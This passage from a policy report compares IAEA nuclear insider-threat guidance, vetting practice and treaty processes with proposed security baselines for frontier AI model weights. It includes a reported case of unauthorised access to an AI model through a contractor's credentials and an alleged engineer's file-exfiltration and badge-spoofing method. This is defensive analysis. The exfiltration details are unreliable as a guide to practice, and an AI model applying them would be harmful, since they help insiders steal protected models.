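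On August 5, 2014, somebody at the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve meant for draining the steam turbine's lubricating oil quickly in a fire, and the oil emptied out. The turbine overheated, and repairs took over four months and cost more than $100 million. No radiation escaped, because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant.

Investigators never identified the saboteur. According to NTI, they found that two employees with access to vital systems had left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria, apparently before the incident. Their departures therefore didn't explain the sabotage, but they suggested that a check at hiring does little to predict what a person will believe a few years later.

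Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of two-person and three-person rules. A saboteur can still break these rules, but cameras and door records then show who went in alone.

In December 2016 the United States sent the IAEA the joint statement from the Nuclear Security Summits on setting up programmes against insider threats, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/908. NTI's paper puts the number of countries supporting the statement at more than 30 in one place and "more than two dozen" in another, and says they include most countries with weapons-usable material.

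NTI thinks INFCIRC/225 still says too little about insiders and proposes a new paragraph recommending that states maintain documented insider programmes, nationally or at each facility, and review them regularly. This would extend the idea beyond the countries that signed the joint statement.

### Checking whether people can be trusted

The IAEA's fullest advice on vetting is *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security* (2023), a draft sent to member states for comment. Booksellers list the final version, *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme for Nuclear Security* (2026), with dates of March and July 2026. It may differ from the draft in details.

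The draft separates the assessment, which gathers information about a person, from the determination, which decides whether to trust them. The state can do both through its own authorities or leave them to the operator, in which case it has to supply the information that only the state holds, such as police records.

The checks follow the graded approach. The IAEA gives this example, in which each row adds to the one above:

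| What the person can reach | Checks |
|---|---|
| Material below Category III | Identity, employment and education |
| Category III material or restricted information | Personal history, finances and criminal record |
| Category II material or confidential information | Character, drug and alcohol tests, and a medical evaluation |
| Category I material or secret information | Psychological assessment and polygraph (lie detector) test |

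Tests for rare behaviour produce many false alarms. Suppose one of a site's 1,000 employees is a thief, and a test catches 80% of thieves but wrongly flags 5% of honest people. The test would flag about 50 honest employees and have a one-in-five chance of missing the thief. The US National Academies concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees. The IAEA presents vetting as a supplement to other controls and wants further inquiries when the information is insufficient.

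The US access authorisation rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 73.56, requires companies to investigate anyone who will enter a plant's protected area without an escort. Companies check identity, past jobs, credit history, character and criminal record, and arrange a psychological assessment. They repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. Employees have to report their own arrests, and supervisors watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Companies also share their records, so they can see whether an applicant has lost access at another plant.

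The fitness-for-duty rules, 10 CFR Part 26, require random drug and alcohol tests, and the number of tests each year must equal at least half the workforce. An employee normally loses access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed violation and for five years after a second. The rules also limit working hours, since an exhausted operator can be dangerous too. They address safety as much as theft, which may be one reason the industry accepts them.

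### Privacy and discrimination

Nuclear vetting collects information a blackmailer would want. The IAEA therefore advises states to collect only what is necessary, log who reads the files, destroy them when they are no longer needed, and vet the people who do the vetting. In 2015 the United States revealed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A central file on everyone who can reach the world's most capable AI models would be an obvious target for the same kind of attacker.

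The draft describes vetting as voluntary but says that people who refuse will probably lose the job offer, or their current job if it requires access. The IAEA suggests letting people appeal against a negative decision where national law permits. American operators must give anyone they turn down the reasons and an impartial review.

To limit discrimination, the IAEA asks assessors to weigh good and bad evidence without prejudice, to avoid judging people they know and never to leave the decision to one person. However, the draft's warning signs, which include undeclared foreign travel and concealed contacts with foreign nationals, could still produce unequal results. An employee with parents and friends abroad has more contacts to declare and so more chances to forget one.

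The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in 2022, after complaints that it had created a perception of bias against people with ties to China. Insider checks at AI companies could create the same perception. Scientists who feel like suspects may leave, and those who stay may report less to the security office. NTI wants security programmes to reduce bias and exclusion, because these make staff worse at recognising and reporting threats.

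The draft also lists dissatisfaction with the employer, difficulty in accepting criticism and changes of mood, which many honest people show. A researcher who objects that her company is releasing a dangerous model is dissatisfied with her employer, and a manager could misuse the list to take away her access. An AI baseline should let employees take such complaints to someone outside their chain of command, and forbid companies from counting them as evidence of disloyalty.

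Mismanagement can also turn staff against an organisation. The IAEA lists favouritism, poor communication and bullying among the causes. NTI describes the case of Jessica Glover, a guard at the Nevada National Security Site who in 2017 reported sexual harassment, an assault during training and reprisals after she complained. NTI argues that guards who are attacking each other cannot trust one another enough to fight a dangerous attacker.

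### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026, an insider problem affected Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most closely guarded AI models. Anthropic had announced that only selected companies could test it. Citing documents and an unnamed source, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

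Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026), which carried Reuters' account. The group behind the access belonged to a private Discord chat (Fortune, 2026) and supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One member of the chat worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. It was apparently not using the model for hacking.

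Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The company confirmed that it was investigating but did not confirm the details of the reports, and it does not appear to have published the result.

Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights. The users could query the model, and would presumably lose access as soon as Anthropic closed the account. But they had bypassed the customer selection meant to prevent misuse. A criminal group with the same access could have used the model to look for software flaws for two weeks, or collected its answers to train an imitation.

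The contractor's employee fits the IAEA's definition of an insider and seems to have needed only access, one of the three advantages. A two-person rule for copying the weights would not have helped. Tying each login to a particular computer would have made the credentials harder to share, and a log of unusual use might have exposed the group sooner. The case supports the draft guidance, which says that suppliers' staff who have sensitive information should get the same checks as the operator's own staff.

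### Who can reach the weights

Frontier AI companies do not appear to publish how many people can copy their weights, though this number greatly affects the risk of insider theft. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming willing to steal the weights, the chance that at least one becomes willing in a given year is about 26% with 300 people and about 2% with 20.

If a theft needs two willing people, the chance falls to about 4% for the group of 300 and about 0.02% for the group of 20. These figures assume that people turn independently. A spy who has recruited one employee will probably ask about others, so the true chance would be higher. The IAEA considers plots between insiders hard to analyse because there are so many combinations. There are 44,850 possible pairs among 300 people and 190 among 20.

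Some employees can do damage without copying anything. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, points out that to do research and testing, companies keep versions of their models that have no safeguards. An employee could ask such a model for help with an attack, or let an outsider do so. The article recommends that companies list all their internal models and protect the riskier ones more strictly.

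Research knowledge, like plutonium, can be stolen slowly. According to a 2024 US indictment, a Google engineer copied text about the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. This method allegedly helped him avoid immediate detection, and he allegedly took more than 500 files over about a year. Also according to the indictment, a colleague scanned the engineer's badge at the office door while the engineer was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. Since copying leaves nothing missing, an AI company can only compare records, for example by checking whether someone whose badge was scanned in California is logging in from Beijing.

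Foreign staff pose a harder problem for AI companies than for most nuclear plants. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and about 37% in the United States. A company that excluded everyone with foreign ties would lose much of its talent, possibly to foreign rivals.

The IAEA suggests asking a foreign employee's home country for background information, or accepting its police certificates. If that country is the one most likely to steal the weights, its answer is of little use, and asking reveals to its intelligence service who works on the most valuable models. Governments should probably skip that step for such countries. They could instead rely on records from the countries where the person has since lived, restricted access at first, and the controls that apply to everyone. Nationality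 alone would also be a poor filter, because spies can bribe citizens too.

Cloud providers add insiders whom the AI company did not hire. Anthropic, for example, runs its models partly on computers belonging to Amazon and Google. A provider's technicians have physical access to the machines, and its administrators may control the software the model runs on. Chips that keep data encrypted even from administrators reduce this risk but don't remove it. A baseline should require the AI company to list every organisation whose staff could reach its weights, and to have contracts with them that require the same checks and immediate removal of access when someone leaves.

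Nuclear facilities commonly escort temporary workers, but the IAEA warns that escorts are not enough to protect computers. An escort can see a technician open a cabinet but probably can't tell what he types. Someone with valid credentials can also reach several separate systems remotely at once, so the IAEA recommends relying less on delay and more on prevention, detection and response.

### What a research company could live with

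Some nuclear measures would hardly bother researchers. Programmers at many companies already have colleagues review their code changes, so requiring a second approval before anyone exports the weights would feel familiar. Automatic logs, false targets and cancelling passwords on an employee's last day take up almost none of researchers' time. But the second approver has to understand the request. An engineer who approves 30 exports a day without reading them creates a record but adds little protection, so exports should be rare.

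Vetting would slow hiring. If a company hires 1,000 people a year and each waits three months for clearance, it loses 250 person-years of work annually. The draft guidance suggests reducing this loss by identifying which jobs need direct access and moving the others to less secure areas. Most new researchers could start at once on small models, and only those who need the most dangerous weights would wait. Drug tests, medical files and polygraphs would be harder to justify for these researchers. A tired or drunk reactor operator can cause an accident, but using cannabis at the weekend does not obviously make a researcher more likely to steal weights.

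Dividing up knowledge would probably slow research the most. An operator at a plutonium plant can work without knowing what happens in the next building, because the procedures are written down and change slowly. AI researchers often solve a problem because they have heard about another team's failed experiment. If ten teams worked in isolation and each repeated one failed $5 million experiment that another had already run, the company would waste $50 million. Strict control of the weights would interrupt far fewer conversations.

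*Closing the AI Security Gap* advises companies to survey their staff before tightening security and to offer people in safety and security teams support such as counselling and ethics advisers. Such support may also help protect against insiders. The IAEA counts good working conditions and recognition among its measures against them because they build loyalty. An employee whom the company has consulted may also be more willing to report a colleague who keeps asking for files he doesn't need.

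## Drafting and approving the guidance

Since 2012 the IAEA has developed the Series with the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, which any member state can join. *Overview of the Fourth Term of the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee*, by the committee's chair and scientific secretary (Lardiez Holgado and Kouts, 2024), reports that membership grew from 55 states in the first term to 71 in the current one, which runs from 2024 to 2026. The number of observer organisations rose from six to ten.

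Members send officials, often from their nuclear regulators. Russia's comments come from Rosatom, the state corporation that runs its nuclear industry. The June 2025 meeting had 74 participants from 49 countries and five international organisations, according to *Chair's report* (2025), a summary by the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body with observer status. Roughly a third of the members therefore seem not to have attended.

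*Understanding Nuclear Security Guidance* (Harris, 2023) describes a four-day meeting in June 2023, which Harris attended for WNTI. Someone presents each draft's scope and goes through the comments, and the members agree whether the draft can move to the next step. Harris doesn't mention any votes. Russia and Ukraine both sent representatives, although they were at war.

The committee normally meets twice a year and expects drafts two months in advance, so missing one meeting can delay a draft by half a year. Members can also use silent approval, under which a text passes unless somebody objects by a deadline.

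### The fourteen steps

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the work into 14 steps and gives a minimum time for each.

| Step | What happens to a security publication | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An IAEA officer writes a profile with the purpose, scope and schedule | 1 month |
| 2 | IAEA staff review the profile | 2 weeks |
| 3 | The committee approves the profile, along with safety committees where the subject concerns them | 3 months |
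| 4 | The Commission on Safety Standards receives the profile for information if it affects safety | None |
| 5 | IAEA staff and outside experts write the draft | 2 to 12 months |
| 6 | IAEA staff review the draft | 1 month |
| 7 | The committee decides whether the draft is ready for all member states | 3 months |
| 8 | Member states have 120 days to comment | 5 to 7 months |
| 9 | The IAEA answers the comments and revises the draft | 1 month |
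| 10 | IAEA staff review it again | 2 months |
| 11 | The committee checks how the IAEA handled the comments and approves the draft | 2 months |
| 12 | A Deputy Director General decides whether to consult further, the IAEA's Publications Committee approves the text, and editors prepare it | 4 months |
| 13 | The Board of Governors approves Fundamentals and Recommendations | 3.5 months |
| 14 | The IAEA publishes the text | 1 month |

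These times add up to between two and just over three years for an Implementing Guide, which skips Step 13. The two-month drafting time applies to an addendum, which changes part of an existing publication but still has to go through the later steps, including the full comment period.

In Step 8, each government consults its own operators and agencies and sends the IAEA a combined response. If an observer's comment conflicts with a member state's, the IAEA gives precedence to the state's. In Step 11, the committee expects objections only to how the IAEA handled earlier comments, which stops members from reopening the whole text.

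Implementing Guides and Technical Guidance need approval only from the committee and the Publications Committee. It is less clear who must approve the upper tiers, Fundamentals and Recommendations. Under the manual, both go to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, but a footnote says this needs confirmation. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024) for the new version of INFCIRC/225 describes the Board step as applying only to safety publications and gives no date for it.

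### The revision of No. 23-G

The revision of the information security guide shows how long the steps take. IAEA staff reviewed the 2015 text in 2021 and found, among other things, that it needed updating to match the Series' newer guidance on computers. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* for the revision is dated March 2022, and the committee approved it at its 21st meeting.

Drafting began later that year. The committee reviewed a draft in spring 2024, and in June the IAEA sent it to member states for comment. States sent their final comments in spring 2025, before the committee's June meeting. The Step 12 draft is dated September 24, 2025.

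The IAEA kept closely to its schedule, so the slow pace was mostly planned. It estimated about 36 weeks of work by outside experts, including three one-week meetings of about eight people, and 16 weeks by its own staff. That is about a year's work for one person, spread over more than four years. Most of that time is spent waiting for meetings, comments and approvals.

### What states argue over

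The IAEA's *NST070, Information Security for Nuclear Security* lists 46 comments that seven countries made in the final committee review, with the IAEA's reply to each. The IAEA rejected only six, and many of the others concerned small points such as changing "and" to "or".

One dispute was over whether the draft should refer to the IAEA's joint Safety and Security Glossary. Saudi Arabia asked for the reference in 2024, and the IAEA (2024) agreed. A year later, Rosatom wanted it removed because the committee had never approved the glossary. Rosatom argued that the glossary takes its terms from the Series, "and not vice versa". If the guidance referred to the glossary, a definition there could change the guidance's meaning without the committee's consent.

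The IAEA removed the disputed references and put several definitions into the text and footnotes. The draft guide to information security reached its final review without a definition of "information security" because the IAEA plans to define the term in the new Fundamentals and Recommendations.

Rosatom also argued that the draft exceeded the IAEA's powers by covering how states should organise the protection of national secrets in general. The IAEA replied that some of the wording came from the 2015 guide, which states had already accepted. It still limited several paragraphs to nuclear security and added that a state could create a separate framework for nuclear information if its national one didn't fit.

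Rosatom wanted to keep the 2015 title, *Security of Nuclear Information*, partly because the new one, *Information Security for Nuclear Security*, didn't match the wording of other texts. The IAEA rejected the request, but at the June meeting the committee considered a revised title and scope that would clarify national and international responsibilities, and put them forward for silent approval. The September draft is titled *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security*, which looks like a compromise.

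The IAEA rejected some proposed changes to keep text that states had already agreed on or requested. Australia wanted to replace "confidential" in the example list of secrecy classes because businesses often use the word for ordinary personal information. The IAEA kept it because states had agreed on the list in 2015. Japan wanted to delete two footnotes that it found misleading, but the IAEA kept them because other states had asked for them.

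### Agreement without revealing secrets

Governments could make these comments without describing their own defences. A state proposes new wording for a numbered paragraph and gives a general reason. For example, Australia asked the IAEA to list details of the design basis threat as sensitive information, which it could do without disclosing anything about its own design basis threat. Each government also combines its operators' comments before sending them, so it can remove anything that would reveal a weakness at a particular plant.

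A state can also accept a sentence in the guidance without explaining how it will follow it. If the text recommends several layers of protection, one country may have three and another six, and neither has to disclose its number. This makes agreement between rivals possible, but it has three drawbacks.

The wording tends to become more general during drafting and approval. Australia asked what the three grades of unacceptable consequence in one diagram meant. The IAEA answered that each state decides this for itself, and removed the grades. The change avoided confusion over an undefined term, but it also took out a hint that some unacceptable consequences are worse than others.

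Drafters also postpone difficult questions. Australia and the IAEA disagreed about whether to write "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" or "criminal or *other* intentional unauthorized acts". The IAEA kept the existing phrase because another group was already discussing the point for the new Fundamentals. The word "other" could affect which acts the guidance covers in a state whose law does not make every unauthorised act a crime.

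Finally, agreed text is hard to change. The IAEA repeatedly defended passages by pointing out that states had accepted them in an earlier publication. This prevents endless renegotiation, but a weak sentence can remain for decades because replacing it requires a new agreement.

### The revision of INFCIRC/225

The central text changes even more slowly. According to the IAEA, awareness of the need for Revision 5 was growing in 2005, but the agency did not publish it until 2011. Work on Revision 6 began in 2019 with three meetings on whether to change the text. More than 100 people from over 60 states took part and concluded that a limited revision was enough.

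The committee endorsed that conclusion in December 2020 but did not approve the detailed plan until the end of 2024. In the meantime, states discussed whether to revise the Fundamentals too, and the IAEA decided to rewrite all four upper-tier documents together to make their terms consistent. Drafting of Revision 6 began in January 2025 and should last until February 2027. Member states will comment from July to October 2027, and the IAEA hopes to publish in the second quarter of 2029. In early 2026 IAEA records still showed all four documents at Step 5.

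If the IAEA meets that date, 18 years will separate Revisions 5 and 6, the longest gap in the text's history. The profile tells drafters to keep the chapters and the level of detail, and to check whether a lower-tier guide could deal with a problem before changing anything. The IAEA wants stability because many national laws and agreements refer to the text.

Case Lackner, in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (2025), also favours modest changes. She thinks states will adopt a short list of improvements sooner than a long one, and that they might still be adding a very ambitious revision to their national rules when the next one arrives. The new text has to last at least ten years, and nobody can predict which technologies will matter most by then. She would therefore name particular threats only where necessary to explain a change of principle.

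She does want the IAEA to correct one large omission. By her count, Revision 5 mentions a "cyber attack" in only two paragraphs and never uses the term "computer security". She would add the subject throughout the text rather than in a separate chapter, which might look optional. On the current schedule, states will not get this change to their main recommendations on physical protection until 2029, although they already have lower-tier guides on computer security.

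NTI builds on Case Lackner's paper and agrees with her about computer security, but wants to go further. She would have states continue to "promote" a security culture and organisations assess their own, whereas NTI would have states require comprehensive programmes. NTI would also make continuous improvement a fundamental principle, so that states regularly collect information about threats and incidents, test their defences and plan upgrades. These changes would be in addition to the new wording on insiders and changing threats described earlier.

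Case Lackner's approach is more likely to get every state's agreement, which she calls "a complicated proposition". But she warns that states will stop using a text that never changes. NTI's version would be more useful to regulators if states accepted it, and the 2027 comment period will be the main test of whether they do.

### The pace compared with AI

Groups writing security standards for AI work much faster, partly because they need far fewer people to agree.

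| Text | Work began | Publication | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/225, Revision 5 | 2005, when awareness of the need grew | 2011 | About 6 years |
| INFCIRC/225, Revision 6 | 2019, with a review of the old text | 2029, if on schedule | About 10 years |
| Revision of No. 23-G | 2021, with a review of the old text | 2026, if on schedule | About 5 years |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Around 2025 | March 2026 | About 1 year |

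The last row overstates the AI group's speed, because the group's first version is an early draft that no government has approved. A fairer comparison is with the first full draft of the No. 23-G revision, which took a little under two years from the start of drafting. The SL5 Task Force updated its text after three months. The US standards agency NIST allowed about two months for comments on its draft about AI data centres, half as long as the IAEA gives its members.

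AI developers can release several generations of models while the IAEA revises one guide. The profile for the revision of No. 23-G predates ChatGPT by eight months. If the best model changed every six months, nine generations would appear in the four and a half years between the profile and publication at the end of 2026. A capability threshold or list of hacking techniques written at the start would be out of date by publication.

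Parts of an AI baseline could still last as long as INFCIRC/225. For example, advice that two people should approve every export of the weights doesn't depend on the model's abilities. Advice about what attackers can do and which models are dangerous goes out of date fastest, and it also matters most for setting priorities.

### All states or a few

The IAEA's open committee gives its guidance broad support. Many governments have a legitimate interest in a baseline for AI security, since a stolen model could do harm in any country. A country is also more likely to adopt rules it helped write.

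If 70 states had to reach consensus, each of them, including any that hope to steal models, would have some power to delay the guidance. Most have no frontier developer, so they would be writing rules for other countries' companies.

A small group could move faster and choose more precise wording. For example, at the Nuclear Security Summits, more than 20 countries pledged not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities and to convert or close existing reactors that use it as soon as feasible. According to NTI, Nigeria and Poland have since eliminated their stocks, while Revision 5 still contains no explicit guidance on reducing the use of this uranium.

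Choosing the group's members would be difficult, though. A group without China would leave out several of the leading open-weight developers, and other states might see a baseline written by the United States and China alone as a way for the two to protect their lead. A small group that includes both countries could publish a first draft, then give every other state 60 days to comment and the right to adopt the result. The nuclear text also began with a panel of experts and gained wider participation later.

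### Lasting principles and changing annexes

A baseline could have a short main text that rarely changes and annexes that change often. The main text might tell states to protect weights in proportion to the harm a theft could cause. The annexes would contain the capability thresholds, the expected hacking tools and the recommended limits on outgoing traffic. Governments could refer to the main text in their laws without having to amend those laws every few months.

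NTI and Case Lackner both expect the lower tiers of the Series to change faster than the upper ones, but revisions have been slow. The IAEA published its guide to the design basis threat in 2009 and revised it in 2021. It also took until 2021 to revise its 2011 guidance on computer security at nuclear facilities, and No. 23-G will be at least 11 years old when its replacement appears. Between 2011 and late 2024, the IAEA issued 29 new publications and only seven revisions. The lower tiers will change faster only if someone has the duty and the staff to update them.

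An AI baseline would therefore need a separate procedure for annexes. A technical group could review each annex every six months and send changes to governments for 30 days of silent approval. The old version would remain the minimum until a new one replaced it, so a deadlock would not leave companies without a rule. A government that objected to a change could opt out for its own companies, and other governments would know which states had done so.

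Annexes also have a political weakness, because they would put the most demanding requirements in the part of the guidance that governments take least seriously, where a small group of specialists could make them stricter or weaker with little public attention. The main text should therefore set some minimum requirements that an annex cannot weaken. For example, it might require outside testing for every model in the highest category.

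### Company staff as drafters or observers

Outside experts already help write nuclear guidance. The IAEA officer in charge of a draft proposes them, sometimes on the advice of committee members, and IAEA directors approve them. WNTI (2025) reports that it took part in the third drafting meeting on the new upper-tier texts in August 2025. Industry and government are also hard to separate when Rosatom speaks for Russia.

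AI companies have a stronger claim to help draft guidance for their industry than nuclear operators have for theirs, because they employ many of the people who understand how frontier models run. Officials working alone might set a traffic limit that makes a popular model impossible to serve, and companies would ignore it or ask for exemptions. Drafters from companies would notice the problem early.

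But a company that helps write a rule can shape it to fit what the company already does. It might also favour expensive measures that smaller competitors cannot afford. The American dispute over the design basis threat showed that industry influence can raise doubts even when nobody proves that it changed the outcome. Company drafters would also have to explain to rivals and foreign officials why a measure is impractical without revealing weaknesses in their own networks.

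Observer status avoids most of these problems but may bring in technical knowledge only after officials have settled the structure. Companies could instead help draft the annexes, where their knowledge matters most, while only government officials approve them. The drafting group should also include independent security testers, who know how attackers get in and do not sell models. Publishing every comment with the reply, as in the No. 23-G revision, would let outsiders see which company asked for a weaker rule. A company could send an objection containing sensitive details to its own government, which would remove them before passing it on.

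## Non-binding guidance and how it gains legal force

Agreement in the committee doesn't oblige any government to act. In paragraph 1.11 of Revision 5, the IAEA states that its recommendations are "not mandatory upon a State". They gain legal force only through other instruments, such as national laws, contracts between governments or treaties.

### Why the Series is only guidance

Governments regard guarding sites on their own territory as a domestic matter. They took this position when they negotiated the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in the late 1970s, according to NTI's page on the treaty. A binding standard could also expose defence secrets, because other governments would want proof that a state was meeting it. Article 6 of the Convention, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, lets a state withhold any information that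 would jeopardise its security or the protection of its nuclear material.

The IAEA publishes safety standards but only guidance on security, partly because of its founding treaty, the Statute. Article III authorises the agency to establish "standards of safety" to protect health and reduce danger to life and property, but has no matching provision for security.

The practical difference between the IAEA's safety standards and its security guidance is smaller than the names suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, Nilsson (2025), who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, points out that states are free to ignore both. The safety standards bind the IAEA in its own work, and under the Statute they apply to projects that use material or equipment the agency provides. A country that gets a research reactor with the IAEA's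 help must therefore meet the safety standards. INFCIRC/225 can apply to the same reactor, but only because the agency's supply agreements refer to it.

Nuclear safety also has a stronger treaty than nuclear security. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety must report on what they have done for the other parties to review, normally every three years. The parties to the physical protection treaty held a review conference in 1992 and did not hold the next, on the amended version, until 2022. Regulators can be more open about safety, since reporting a failed valve doesn't help a thief the way reporting a broken camera does.

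### National law

The simplest way for a country to make the guidance binding is to write it into its own rules. A regulator changes "should" to "must" in a regulation or licence, and an operator that ignores the requirement then breaks the law.

Countries also use their own laws to influence how other countries protect nuclear material. Under American export rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges whether a foreign buyer's protection is at least comparable to what INFCIRC/225 recommends before it licenses a shipment of nuclear material. It relies on visits, exchanges of information, and written assurances from the buyer's government.

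American regulations that adopt an outside publication cover only the edition that officials approved. When the IAEA publishes Revision 6, the NRC will have to amend its rule to adopt it. An AI baseline with frequently changing annexes would need another method, such as citing the annexes in licences that officials can renew each year.

### A fuel sale with a security condition

Suppose Country A agrees to sell reactor fuel to Country B. The two governments first sign an agreement that requires all the nuclear material it covers to be protected at INFCIRC/225 level. In 2010, Everton and colleagues reported that all of Australia's agreements to supply uranium contained this requirement, and that US and Canadian agreements had similar provisions.

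Country B then has to make its operators comply. The fuel is enriched to 4.5%, so each year's delivery contains 1,125 kg of uranium-235. This puts it in Category III, for which B's regulator requires at least a limited access area. Country A checks B's assurances before it licenses the first shipment.

The condition also covers the plutonium that forms in the fuel during use. A year's used fuel contains about 250 kg of it. If B separates this plutonium, B will have 125 times the amount at which Category I begins. Supply agreements often require the supplier's consent to separation, so A can refuse until B has an inner area and enough guards. The United States and India agreed on visits for such a case. The visitors may look at the perimeter and entry points of a reprocessing plant, enter its central alarm station and help write a confidential joint report.

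If a supplier country's visitors found a serious weakness in a buyer's protection of nuclear material, the supplier would probably start by asking for talks. The agreement between Australia and the United States lets either government request a review when it thinks the protection needs improving. If the buyer refused to act, the supplier could stop selling. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so the buyer would take the threat seriously unless it could buy elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reduces the risk that a buyer could avoid the requirements by switching suppliers, because its members have agreed to require protection from their customers.

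Supply agreements can make the guidance binding only if its text is detailed enough to enforce, which is why Revision 5 kept its detail. If a later revision cut that detail, suppliers could add the IAEA's Implementing Guides to their agreements, but Everton and colleagues thought these might be too prescriptive for a treaty. They suggested judging most civil sites on their overall security systems and requiring the detailed guidance only at sites with Category I material.

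### The Convention and its Amendment

In its original form, the Convention mainly covers civilian nuclear material in international transport. Parties must protect shipments at set levels and refuse to export or import material without assurances that it will have that protection. They must also criminalize theft and certain other acts, and either prosecute or extradite suspects. Guidance can't create crimes or a duty to extradite.

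The 2005 Amendment extended the treaty to material in domestic use and storage, and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Parties must create and maintain a protection regime, apply the twelve Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and share information about sabotage and credible threats of it. Nilsson explains that the qualifier allows for differences in countries' facilities and threats. It also gives governments an easy excuse to spend little.

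The treaty does not provide for inspections. It lets one party take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but parties can opt out, and NTI lists China, France, Russia, Israel and Pakistan among those that have. Neither version covers military material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock.

The Amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, or 102 states, which took almost eleven years. The United States ratified in July 2015 and Pakistan in March 2016, and the Amendment came into force on May 8, 2016. South Africa, which still has highly enriched uranium from its former weapons programme, did not accept it until February 2024.

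In mid-2025 the IAEA counted 165 parties to the Convention and 138 to the Amendment. In its September 2026 Nuclear Security Index, NTI (2026) counted 47 countries that had not yet ratified the amended Convention, presumably including some that never joined the original. In 2025 Iran, North Korea and Egypt were party to neither the Convention nor the Amendment, and Egypt is building its first nuclear power station.

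### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can bind every member state without ratification by acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It did so in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, a few months after Abdul Qadeer Khan's network was exposed. The resolution requires all states to maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection for materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control their export.

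UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection measures, but it doesn't define that phrase or mention INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection. INFCIRC/225 is still the obvious text for a government to cite when it wants to show that its measures are appropriate. The IAEA's Board of Governors treated the resolution as part of the legal framework for nuclear security in its plan for 2006 to 2009. A Security Council committee collects reports from states and offers to match them with donors, but it can't punish a government for poor security.

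The Security Council could pass a similar resolution requiring states to protect dangerous model weights from criminals and terrorists. The United States and China each have a veto, but might accept it because it would not restrict their own spies. Other governments would probably object, as some did in 2004, to fifteen states making law for everyone.

### Summit pledges

At the Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, leaders made political promises with no legal force. In the most relevant one, from 2014, 35 countries pledged to meet the intent of the IAEA's main security recommendations, assess their own performance and periodically invite outside reviews. After signing, a country would find it politically embarrassing to tell its own regulator that the guidance was optional.

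The summits also seem to have sped up the Amendment. It had 36 parties in May 2010, nearly five years after its adoption, and gained 66 more in the next six years. According to the *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), a survey of nuclear policies published by Hiroshima for Peace, 15 states joined in 2016 and seven in 2017, but only two to five a year from 2018 to 2022. Part of the slowdown came from the keenest states having already joined. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the summits with raising the status of the IAEA's nuclear security office and steadily increasing its funding.

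### Whether guidance changes what states do

The Hiroshima report found that every country it surveyed except North Korea, for which it had no information, had done something to apply Revision 5, though to very different degrees. This evidence is weak because it comes mostly from the governments themselves, which have also published less about their measures since the summits ended.

Canada shows how slowly guidance can gain legal force. In 2015, a team of foreign experts visited at Canada's invitation and suggested that its rules follow the international principles and recommendations more closely. The government published draft regulations to do this in November 2022, but according to the report's account of 2023, they were not yet final. More than ten years after Revision 5, the old regulations still had no explicit requirements for security culture, the protection of sensitive information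 or cybersecurity.

But binding law doesn't seem to have worked any faster. In December 2013, Canada ratified the Amendment, whose twelve principles include security culture and confidentiality. Canadian plants may have met those two without explicit regulations, but ratification apparently didn't make Canada rewrite its rules quickly.

NTI's 2026 Index is more pessimistic, reporting that most countries with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities are making slow or no progress on basic practices. Vetting and insider-threat programmes remain weak or absent, and most countries' computer security requirements are outdated, incomplete or untested. The United States had the largest fall in score of any country since the Index began, mainly because NTI judges that the NRC has become less independent. The United States has accepted a legal duty to have an independent regulator under Principle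 D of the Amendment.

A stronger treaty might have achieved more, but governments probably wouldn't have agreed to one. The *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (Bowen, Cottee et al., 2016) describes the 1980 Convention as a diluted form of what the IAEA's General Conference had proposed in 1975. The proposal covered all civilian material, facilities and transport, but negotiators narrowed it to material in international transit. The IAEA's guidance, INFCIRC/225, had covered domestic sites all along, but no treaty did until 2016. The IAEA revised its guidance four times between the Convention's entry into force and 2016.

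States are still reluctant. In 2023 the IAEA's General Conference added a passage to its yearly resolution on nuclear security that calls joining these treaties a "voluntary and sovereign decision". In 2024 it again only encouraged states to join.

Guidance has also supplied the text for later law. The Convention's table of material categories came from the 1977 version of INFCIRC/225, and the Amendment's principles came from the 1999 version. If governments had insisted on a treaty first, they would have had less to draw on when writing it. On this record, guidance by itself mostly helps governments that already want better security, while others need pressure from a supplier, a regulator or a summit.

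### AI laws that could carry a baseline

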